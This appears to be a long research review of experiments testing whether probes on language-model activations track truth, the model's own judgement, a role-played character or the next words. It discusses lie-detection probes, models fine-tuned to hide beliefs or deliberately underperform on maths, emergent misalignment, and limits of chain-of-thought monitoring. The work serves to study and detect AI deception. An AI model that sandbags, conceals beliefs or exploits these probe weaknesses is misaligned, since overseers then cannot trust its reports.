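| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
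| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only probe and the judgement direction both followed the judgement in all eight transfers. The correctness direction scored below chance for correctness every time, although the 95% interval for the last row just includes 0.5. Correctness and judgement are always opposite on these answers, so the correctness direction's score of 0.167 for correctness is also a score of 0.833 for judgement.

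A change of subject doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the correctness direction still scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases (0.219 to 0.483) when Lu fitted and tested the directions on different questions of the same kind. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, where the correctness direction scored 0.693 for correctness. That model's activations therefore contain some information about whether a maths answer is right that its judgement doesn't reflect. Some of this information could come from answer length, since the two groups of disagreement cases differed in length by more than a standard deviation.

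Other probes trained on correctness have done better within a single dataset. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge fixed claims instead of their own answers. On the TruthfulQA claims where each model was most confident, 39% of the judgements were wrong. In every model, probes trained on other TruthfulQA claims ranked these claims by truth better than the model's confidence did. The probes might have learned what false answers in that benchmark look like, but they weren't just copying the model's judgements.

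### Why the correctness direction can go wrong

The models endorsed their correct answers more often than their wrong ones. OLMo, for example, endorsed 74% of the correct film answers in its sample and 23% of the wrong ones. This could be part of the reason the correctness-only probe predicts the judgements without being trained on them, but it can't be the main reason. The correctness direction gives equal weight to all four groups, which removes the correlation between correctness and endorsement, and in seven of the eight transfers its AUROC for judgement was within about 0.04 of the correctness-only probe's. In the eighth, OLMo from films to maths, its AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.686 for the correctness-only probe.

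A better explanation is that correctness and judgement affect the activations in overlapping directions. Suppose that a Yes in the earlier example adds 2 to *both* numbers and a No subtracts 2 from both. The correctness direction is still (2, 0), because the judgement cancels when we compare answers with the same judgement. But the judgement now also changes the first number of every activation, which is the number this direction reads:

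| Group | Activation | Score on the correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | (3, 2) | 6 |
| Wrong but endorsed | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Correct but rejected | (−1, −2) | −2 |
| Wrong and rejected | (−3, −2) | −6 |

The subtraction removed the model's judgement from the probe's weights but not from the activations the probe scores. Correct answers still score higher than wrong ones that the model judged the same way, but the judgement affects the score more than correctness does.

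Lu's data fit this pattern. In a regression on all four groups, the correctness direction's scores on the new subject depended on both correctness (coefficients from 0.098 to 0.226) and judgement (0.347 to 0.685). In six of the eight transfers, the judgement direction had a larger coefficient for correctness than the correctness direction did.

The regression compares answers to the same question. This matters because the models gave their right and wrong answers the same judgement in 46% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model and subject. Many of the wrong answers the models endorsed must therefore come from questions where they endorsed both answers, and many of the correct answers they rejected must come from questions where they rejected both. A probe that only detected whether a question looked familiar could do well on the disagreement cases, but it would give both answers to the same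 question similar scores.

### Likelihood, length and the word "Yes"

For most of the other checks, Lu reports the judgement direction's AUROC for judgement minus the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness. This difference ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 across the eight transfers. It is less informative than the separate AUROCs, because it would also be positive if both directions transferred but the judgement direction transferred better.

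The probes could have been detecting the probability the model assigned to its own answer. When Lu adjusted the scores for the response's average log probability and length, the difference was still between 0.180 and 0.751. Likelihood can't explain the result on the film questions, because the correct but rejected answers tended to be the more likely ones in all four models. It explains more of OLMo's transfer from films to maths, where the adjustment reduced the difference from 0.334 to 0.180. Matching the two groups on length instead left a difference of at least 0.198, but sometimes required discarding more than four fifths of the answers.

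Lu tested whether the directions only tracked a tendency to say "Yes" by applying them to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to a two-choice version of TruthfulQA. Lu inserted each possible answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model to judge it. When the model answered with the usual Yes or No, the judgement direction scored above 0.5 for judgement and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 for correctness in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and benchmark.

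Lu then had the models reply X or Y instead, with X meaning "correct" in one prompt and "incorrect" in the other, and averaged the two results. The difference remained positive in all 16 combinations (0.176 to 0.682). Four of these estimates are very uncertain because, on MMLU, Llama rejected only 13 correct answers and OLMo only 4.

Qwen2.5-7B's 17,856 film questions yielded only 912 pairs, and OLMo's 5,549 maths problems only 362, so this selective sample doesn't show how often a correctness probe would go wrong in ordinary use. The confidence filter doesn't seem to create the effect, though. The difference was positive in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer when Lu kept every judgement, however uncertain, and in 252 when Lu applied the usual cut-offs to each answer separately.

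### A sincere mistake would look the same

A probe that reads belief should give a high score to a wrong answer the model believes, such as 14 × 14 = 197, and a low score to a correct answer the model thinks is wrong. Lu found this pattern, so the results count against the claim that the probes read truth, but not against the claim that they read belief.

Many of the judgements could well be sincere. Nobody gave the models a reason to misreport, and a model that names the right actor in one of eight attempts may have guessed luckily and then sincerely rejected the answer. Separating belief from self-report would require answers that a model endorses but internally represents as wrong. Some of the endorsed answers may be like this, but the data do not identify them.

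The activations come from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement appears, so the probe isn't simply reading an upcoming "Yes". It might still be reading something that inclines the model to say "Yes" later, whether or not that amounts to a belief. Lu suggests that the judgements could draw on familiarity, fluency or a general policy about how to respond. The models differed a lot in how readily they endorsed their own answers. In the samples, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed three quarters of its wrong maths answers, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its correct film answers.

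A correctness probe doesn't always follow the model's self-judgement. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied the frozen probe after a user asked the model to answer again. When the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38 on average, but the probability the model gave, when asked, that its answer was true rose by only 0.012. The probe's score also rose by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with a correct one that the user had supplied.

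Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. If so, it doesn't simply copy the model's self-judgement either. But the finding is less general than Lu's. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, its score still rose for wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B kept, but the effect didn't hold in four other models.

### Correct programs and correct verdicts

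Models that write code often judge it too, and tests can show whether a program works. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained separate probes to predict whether a program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. They cite Lu's finding as a reason to separate the two.

A verdict is correct if the model accepts a working program or rejects a faulty one. Lu's judgement label, by contrast, records only whether the model said Yes. A probe for verdict correctness estimates whether to trust the model's verdict rather than predicting what the verdict will be. It is not trained to score rejecting a working program differently from accepting a faulty one, since both verdicts are incorrect.

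Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs for two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). Each model then judged its own programs with a Yes or No. Unlike Lu, they took activations from the position where the model was about to give its verdict. These are the AUROCs of their linear probes:

| Model | Target | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench |
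|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Program correct | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Verdict correct | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Program correct | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Verdict correct | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |

The probes for program correctness partly transferred to the other benchmark, while those for verdict correctness fell to about chance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu, whose correctness direction failed to transfer, because Lu tested only answers on which correctness and judgement disagree, whereas Campos and colleagues tested all the programs together. The model's verdicts were better than chance, so a probe that only read the upcoming verdict would also predict program correctness better than chance. After transfer, the probes did no better than the model's own probability of "Yes",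 except in one case where they led by 0.006. Testing the probes only on wrongly judged programs could show whether they followed the program's correctness or the verdict, but the study doesn't report such a test.

The probes may also have been detecting how hard the problem was. When Campos and colleagues trained on programs in one language and tested on another, their methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 for program correctness. The AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared only programs written for the same problem.

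They also trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. Tested on the same languages it was trained on, this probe predicted whether the program would be correct with an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe on the activations just before the verdict. The model can't have a belief about a program it hasn't written yet, so the earlier probe must be decoding something about the problem.

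## When a model plays a character, does the probe follow the character?

A model that endorses its own wrong answer may believe it, but role-play produces false answers that the same model contradicts elsewhere. For example, a chatbot normally says that NASA did not fake the 1969 Moon landing, but says that it did if first told that it is a conspiracy theorist. A probe that reads the model's default view should score the conspiracy theorist's reply as false, while one that follows the character, or whatever the model is saying at the moment, should score it as true.

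It is debatable whether a model playing a character is lying, since we don't usually call actors liars. In their study of role-play, von Klinski and colleagues count any reply that contradicts the default assistant's view as a lie, because the user gets the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

The characters come from the present day (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), from fiction (a wizard from *Harry Potter*, a Party member from *1984*) and from history (a medieval physician, a Ptolemaic astronomer). A short system prompt sets up each one, for example "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." The prompts describe the character but contain no instructions for answering the questions.

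Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as the character, for a total of 8,916 replies. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and gave a clearly wrong answer in character. A language model did the first check, and one of the researchers reviewed what was left.

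They used these replies to test eight linear probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The probes differ mainly in their training data.

In the first test, every true reply follows the assistant's prompt and every false reply follows a character's prompt. A probe could get a perfect AUROC here by recognising the prompt, even if it detected nothing about truth. Several of the earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw, in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest revealed the label.

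The second test removes this shortcut. The researchers take the assistant's true reply and the character's false reply, and insert each after the *character's* prompt as if the model had just written it there. The prompt is now the same for both, so it can't help the probe tell them apart. These are the AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 characters:

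| What the probe was trained on | Each reply under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
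| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Every reply in the second test agrees with either the assistant or the character, so 0.328 for the assistant's view means 0.672 for the character's.

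When von Klinski and colleagues inserted both replies after the *assistant's* prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.991. The probe gives the same two replies nearly opposite rankings depending on which character the model is supposed to be, so the use of inserted text that the model wouldn't have written doesn't explain the failure by itself.

### The "Did you lie?" probe

Cooney and colleagues, who developed this probe, ask the model which country a famous city is in, after instructing it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then ask the model whether it lied, and train the probe on the activations at its Yes or No answer. They use only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which they take as evidence that it believes the correct answer.

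The denials matter because if every lie ended in a confession, the "Yes" or "No" would match the label on every example, and the probe could learn to read only that word. Lies followed by "No" prevent this, but a "Yes" still always follows a lie in the training data, because Cooney and colleagues discard examples in which an honest model wrongly confesses.

This could explain why the probe follows the character. When asked whether it lied, a model playing a conspiracy theorist might well say "Yes" after calling the Moon landing real and "No" after calling it fake. Nothing in the training data would teach the probe to discount that "Yes". Under the assistant's prompt, the model would presumably give the opposite answers, which fits the AUROC of 0.991. Scoring the probe against the model's own Yes or No answers in the persona test would show whether this explanation is right.

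A probe that follows the character may still be reading belief correctly, because role-play may change what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues warn of this possibility, and Smith and colleagues suspect that their Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed.

Llama 3.3 70B is also poorly suited to any method that relies on self-reports. The ordinary version falsely confessed on four of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. It also admitted to habits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. But these false confessions are unlikely to fully explain the drop in the probe's score on Llama, because the score fell even further on Gemma 4 31B, from 1.000 to 0.171.

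### Likelihood, a character's belief and compliance

Placing both replies under the character's prompt removes one shortcut but introduces others. The model would be unlikely to give the true reply, and giving it would violate the instruction to play the character. A probe that tracks likelihood or obedience would therefore appear to follow the character. In the first test, by contrast, Llama gave the true reply a higher average log-likelihood than the false one in 83.1% of pairs.

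Von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

| Confounder | Set-up | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the earlier answers are mostly wrong. Is 11 prime? | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but doesn't have to say so. What is 7 × 6? | 42 | 13 |
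| Compliance | The answer must be in square brackets. What is 7 + 6? | (13) | [11] |

On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. The compliance test was by far the hardest. Eight of the nine versions scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on it, so they usually ranked a wrong sum in the right brackets above a right sum in the wrong ones. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956, but it failed the first persona test (0.196) and the test with Nora (0.000).

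The likelihood test is easier to pass than it looks. Each round of the quiz prints the correct answer as a "factual assessment" before the model replies, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that answer. Jayabahu's secret-bit game had a similar weakness because its prompt also stated the fact the probe was supposed to find.

The researchers suggest that these confounders explain at least part of the failure under the character's prompt. The evidence is mixed. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance, the worst of all, yet its score hardly changed when both replies came under the character's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe showed the opposite pattern on Gemma 4, scoring at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 under the character's prompt. The researchers conclude from this result that other confounders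 probably remain.

One candidate is the point of view from which the model judges the reply. The prompt about Nora describes what she thinks and says the answer may contradict her, whereas the other prompt tells the model to *be* the conspiracy theorist. A probe that reads the model's judgment of its own reply could therefore pass the Nora test and fail the conspiracy theorist test.

### Training on forced wrong answers

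The new probe learns partly from true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, including negated ones. The most important addition is a set of yes-or-no questions with an instruction that requires the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt reads "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as the answer in one copy and "No" in another, and label the "Yes" as honest because it is correct.

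On these questions, the instructed answer is always false, but the model assigns it over 99% of the probability divided between the two words. On the ordinary statements, the true answer is usually the more likely one. A probe that relied on likelihood or obedience would therefore get many of the training labels wrong. The same remedy worked in the secret-bit game, where adding labelled lies to the training data let a probe recover the true bit.

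The new probe scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests in Llama. This isn't surprising for likelihood and compliance, because the researchers chose the training data to rule them out. The persona results are more impressive, since the probe never saw a character in training. Its average AUROC was at least 0.900 in both persona tests for all three models.

The forced wrong answers account for only part of the improvement. The researchers started from the probe trained on plain statements and changed one thing at a time. Reading the activations at the marker that ends a turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the AUROC in the first persona test from 0.628 to 0.900. Putting the statements in chat format barely changed that figure. Adding the forced wrong answers raised it from 0.899 to 0.981, even without the chemistry statements. They had a larger effect on compliance,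 where they raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000.

Fictional characters remained the hardest. Under the wizard's prompt, the probe scored 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that novels and fan writing describe these fictional worlds so thoroughly that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

A more serious reason to doubt that forced wrong answers are enough comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), in which Lampinen, Li and colleagues tried much the same remedy on Gemma 3 27B. They first fitted a "factuality" probe on general yes-or-no questions. Its output reversed after a short exchange in which the user said it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. They then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and fitted a new probe,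 so that it would identify the correct answer in both settings.

They tested this more robust probe in longer conversations. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

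In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of role-play rather than changing beliefs, partly because the scores reversed so easily. They also got similar reversals when they replayed conversations that the model had never taken part in.

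The two remedies differ in their details. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and some of the questions about machine consciousness have no agreed answers. The chakra questions are clearer, and the model was one of the three that von Klinski and colleagues used. Their persona tests consist of a single question and reply, and they acknowledge that models tend to drift into other characters over long conversations, so a probe that doesn't follow the character after a one-sentence prompt might still do so after ten turns.

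### What the default assistant never says

The persona results all depend on how the model's default belief is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is practical, but it uses the assistant's answer as the label for its belief. A probe that predicted what the assistant would normally say about the Moon landing would get a perfect score, whether or not the model represents that answer as true. The test can distinguish a probe that tracks the default answer from one that tracks the character's answer, but not from one that tracks a belief the assistant never reports.

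A model trained to deny some fact in every ordinary conversation would give the same denial in all five samples. If the researchers didn't know the fact, they would mistake the denial for the model's belief. If they did know it, their filter would discard the question because the assistant's answer was wrong. Either way, they would not test the probe on the lie.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build models of this kind by training 13 models to hide something even when not prompted to. Some behaved as though they knew that the user was a woman, but denied it when asked. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

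A model could learn to produce such denials without representing them as false. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. One task was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

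The "Did you lie?" probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored 0.85 when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret, so fine-tuning seems to cause the drop rather than this type of lie.

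A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that the score is this high partly because they had selected lies that show up in the reasoning.

### Do models believe what their characters say?

If playing a character changes what a model believes, a probe that follows the character may be working correctly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of giving a model a new outlook. For each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, they wrote false statements the person would have accepted and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

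The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts. The next lightest was fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. Other methods were a more thorough form of character training and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

They trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, and put the scores on a common scale:

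$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here s is the probe's raw score for a statement, and the two averages are its mean scores for statements known to be false and for statements known to be true. An average false statement gets 0 and an average true one gets 1.

In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on the character's answers raised the probe's scores for false claims that the character would believe by only 0.05, on a scale where the distance from false to true is 1. Yet the model identified as the character in 98.4% of its replies when asked who it was. In the version with emergent misalignment, the scores rose by 0.28 for claims that denied or praised historical atrocities, but by only 0.01 for ordinary false statements.

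What these numbers mean depends on what the probe reads:

| If the probe reads | Playing Darwin should | Emergent misalignment should |
|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | Change little, if the model is acting | Raise scores, if its beliefs have changed |
| What the current character accepts | Raise scores a lot | Raise scores, if the model now plays a villain |
| How likely a sentence is | Raise scores, since Darwin might say it | Raise scores, since the model might say it |

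The rise of 0.05 is evidence against the probe simply following the character. It fits Sturgeon and colleagues' interpretation that the model keeps its modern beliefs while it acts. The rise of 0.28 is harder to interpret because it is consistent with all three readings. The researchers argue that emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. As further evidence, they report that the misaligned model stood by 56% of its false claims when challenged, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned characters.

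The two figures aren't directly comparable because the training differed and the statements did too, with one set about superseded science and history and the other about atrocities. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained one character, Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and the same number of examples (7,049) as the misaligned model. The rise was 0.17 for the character and 0.44 for the misaligned model. The character's rise is still smaller, but its beliefs now appear to have changed too.

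The 0.05 result doesn't cover prompting, which the researchers measured differently. When a prompt told the model to be a historical figure, the probe's scores for false statements fell. On the probe's raw scale, they fell by 0.86 less for claims the figure would have believed than for matched claims the figure would have rejected. So the probe responds to the character, but not enough to move the claims the figure would have believed into the region of true statements.

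Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false. For emergent misalignment, the original frozen probe showed an even larger rise, so the new probe didn't create the effect. The choice of probe matters more for the thorough character training, where scores for claims the character would believe rose by 0.201 more than those for matched claims with the new probe, but by only about 0.04 more with the frozen one. After further checks, the researchers attributed most of this difference to the scale rather than the direction.

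They caution that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Their own figures show some sign of this. The false claims that a character would believe scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. Even in the ordinary model, claims about the aether don't score like plainly false statements, perhaps because so many old books treat it as real.

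The statements appear in the user's turn, so the model isn't asserting them or being asked to judge them. This makes the probe less likely to be reading an upcoming answer, but the probe might also miss something that happens only when the model speaks in character. The researchers report that their results didn't change much when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found much larger shifts with a one-sentence prompt. The researchers trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B while it played an American liberal or conservative. The probes stayed largely accurate on ordinary facts. But on disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of truth assigned by the linear probe was 86% with no character, 98% for the liberal, and well below 50% for the conservative.

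These probes read the last token before the model replies, where its upcoming answer is likely to be prominent. They also matched the model's behaviour when it departed from its role. When the model played a conservative, it rarely took positions such as denying climate change, and the probes still scored many conservative claims as untrue. This suggests that the probes may follow the model's upcoming answer more closely than what the character is supposed to believe. The topic may matter too, since a model's default view of a disputed political claim is probably less settled than its view of where Paris is.

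## During written reasoning, does a probe read a settled conclusion or the next words?

Most of the tests above used short replies, where a probe reads activations just before or just after the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens per question on average. A probe can often predict a model's final answer long before the text states it. This could mean that the model has already reached its conclusion, but there are other explanations.

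Suppose a model is working on a four-option question and will eventually answer B. It has just written "Now consider option", and the next token will be "C". A probe at this position could be reading any of three things:

| Target | In this example |
|---|---|
| The next candidate the model will mention | C |
| The model's eventual answer | B |
| A view the model already holds | B, another option or none |

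The last two are easy to confuse. If a model tends to choose the longest option, a probe could predict its answer from the options' lengths before the model has settled on one.

### Predicting the answer before the text reveals it

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, many of which mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

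Their main method is an attention probe, which classifies a weighted combination of the activation vectors of all the tokens so far, rather than a single token's vector. The probe learns how much weight to give each vector. They trained it on reasoning cut off at random points, using the letter the model eventually chose as the label.

The second method, forced answering, cuts off the reasoning and inserts text that makes the model answer immediately. In the third, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the text so far and predicts the letter, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't show a preference.

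For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted the model's final letter correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on single tokens was correct only 31.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. So the final answer doesn't seem readable in the same way at every token. The attention probe can use earlier tokens where it is readable, including those in the question, and in some layers it beat chance before the model had started reasoning.

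On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. These are the average differences in slope:

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
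|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe's predictions improved. This was true of DeepSeek-R1 on hard questions, but only partly true of GPT-OSS. Some of the early gap on easy questions may exist because the monitor was told to prefer "N/A" to guessing too early, while the probe always had to pick a letter.

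Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In a blog post about the study, they say they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

Smaller models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task involving anachronisms, social norms or sports. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most.

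### Why call the decoded answer a belief?

A probe's accurate prediction of the final letter doesn't by itself show that the model believes anything yet. Forced answering, which makes the model stop reasoning and answer, provides more direct evidence. On easy questions, the model would often already give its final answer.

One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B over 90% from the start, and its confidence did not change while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times. This also counts against the idea that the probe was reading the next option to be mentioned, since its prediction would then have moved from letter to letter.

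On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe at first predicted B. At step 38 the model's reasoning mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Boppana and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on MMLU-Redux. These moments occurred 0.020 times per step in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 0.045 times per step in the others. This suggests that the probe's confidence is related to the model's uncertainty. But individual changes of direction didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's output, and which came first varied between models and datasets.

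The probe's confidence was also a good guide to when the reasoning could stop. The researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This reduced token use by 67.7% on MMLU-Redux while keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy, and by 33.4% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

One of their controls, an attention probe trained on random labels, is less informative. It scored 28.2%, which they take as evidence that the real probe reads out existing information and doesn't work out the answer itself. But no probe can learn anything from random labels that helps with new questions, so even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would have scored poorly.

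The rest of the evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek-R1 had often settled on an answer early, but it supports the forced answers more strongly than the probe, because the probe's training label was the eventual answer. In two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the calculation in progress interfered with the forced answers and that the probe was closer to the model's true belief. The probe may instead have been predicting an answer that the model would not yet have given.

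### Two probes at the same position

A chain of thought often names several candidate answers before it reaches a conclusion. Just before each name, the activations must contain the information the model needs to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore trained two probes on the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

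Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, such as following a chain of rules to a conclusion. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them when asked to write out its reasoning. Han and colleagues kept only the correct solutions in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. They took the activation just before the first such mention, so the next candidate named always differed from the final answer.

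Each probe gives candidate k the score

$$s_k = (Ux) \cdot (Va_k)$$

Here x is the activation and a_k is a vector representing candidate k. The matrices U and V reduce each vector to four numbers, and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

With K candidates, random guessing identifies the final answer 1/K of the time. The next mention is easier to guess because it is always a wrong candidate. A probe that had only learned to rule out the right candidate would guess the next mention correctly 1/(K − 1) of the time, which is every time when there are two candidates. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, encountered this problem when looking for the option that a model had not chosen.

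Han and colleagues subtract a different baseline from each accuracy for this reason. Their emission gap is

$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - \overline{\tfrac{1}{K-1}}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - \overline{\tfrac{1}{K}}\right]$$

where the bars stand for averages over the puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 0.966 of the time, against a baseline of 0.234. The probe for the final answer scored 0.221, against 0.186. This gives

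$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

or 0.696 before rounding the inputs. The gap was also large in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.575. A probe at these positions could tell which candidate the model was about to name, but hardly anything about which one it would choose.

The next word is bound to be prominent in the last layer, but the gap also appears in earlier layers. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, the probe could already read the next mention with an accuracy of 0.906. Its accuracy for the final answer stayed near its baseline at every layer tested.

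The answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. The probe may have found the word the model was about to write, though a researcher who looked only at the peak might think it had found the model's decision.

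Despite the low score for the final answer, the model could still contain that information in a signal too weak for the probe to detect, or in a different form. To find out how strong a signal the probe could detect, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the activations. Accuracy rose to 0.975 at full strength, but was 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth. In an exploratory test, they also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. This changed the next mention to the other candidate in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

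These results don't show that earlier probes for the final answer were decoding the next candidate the model would name. Han and colleagues trained a separate probe for each target, and the one for the final answer mostly failed. A more direct test would be to take a probe that predicts the final answer well elsewhere, freeze it, and apply it just before the model names a different candidate.

### A case where the final answer dominates

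Han and colleagues came closer to the conditions of the Boppana study in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. They let the model reason at length about MMLU questions and used an attention probe that could attend to all the earlier text. They then tested the probe at points where the model would refer to an option other than its final answer within the next 64 tokens.

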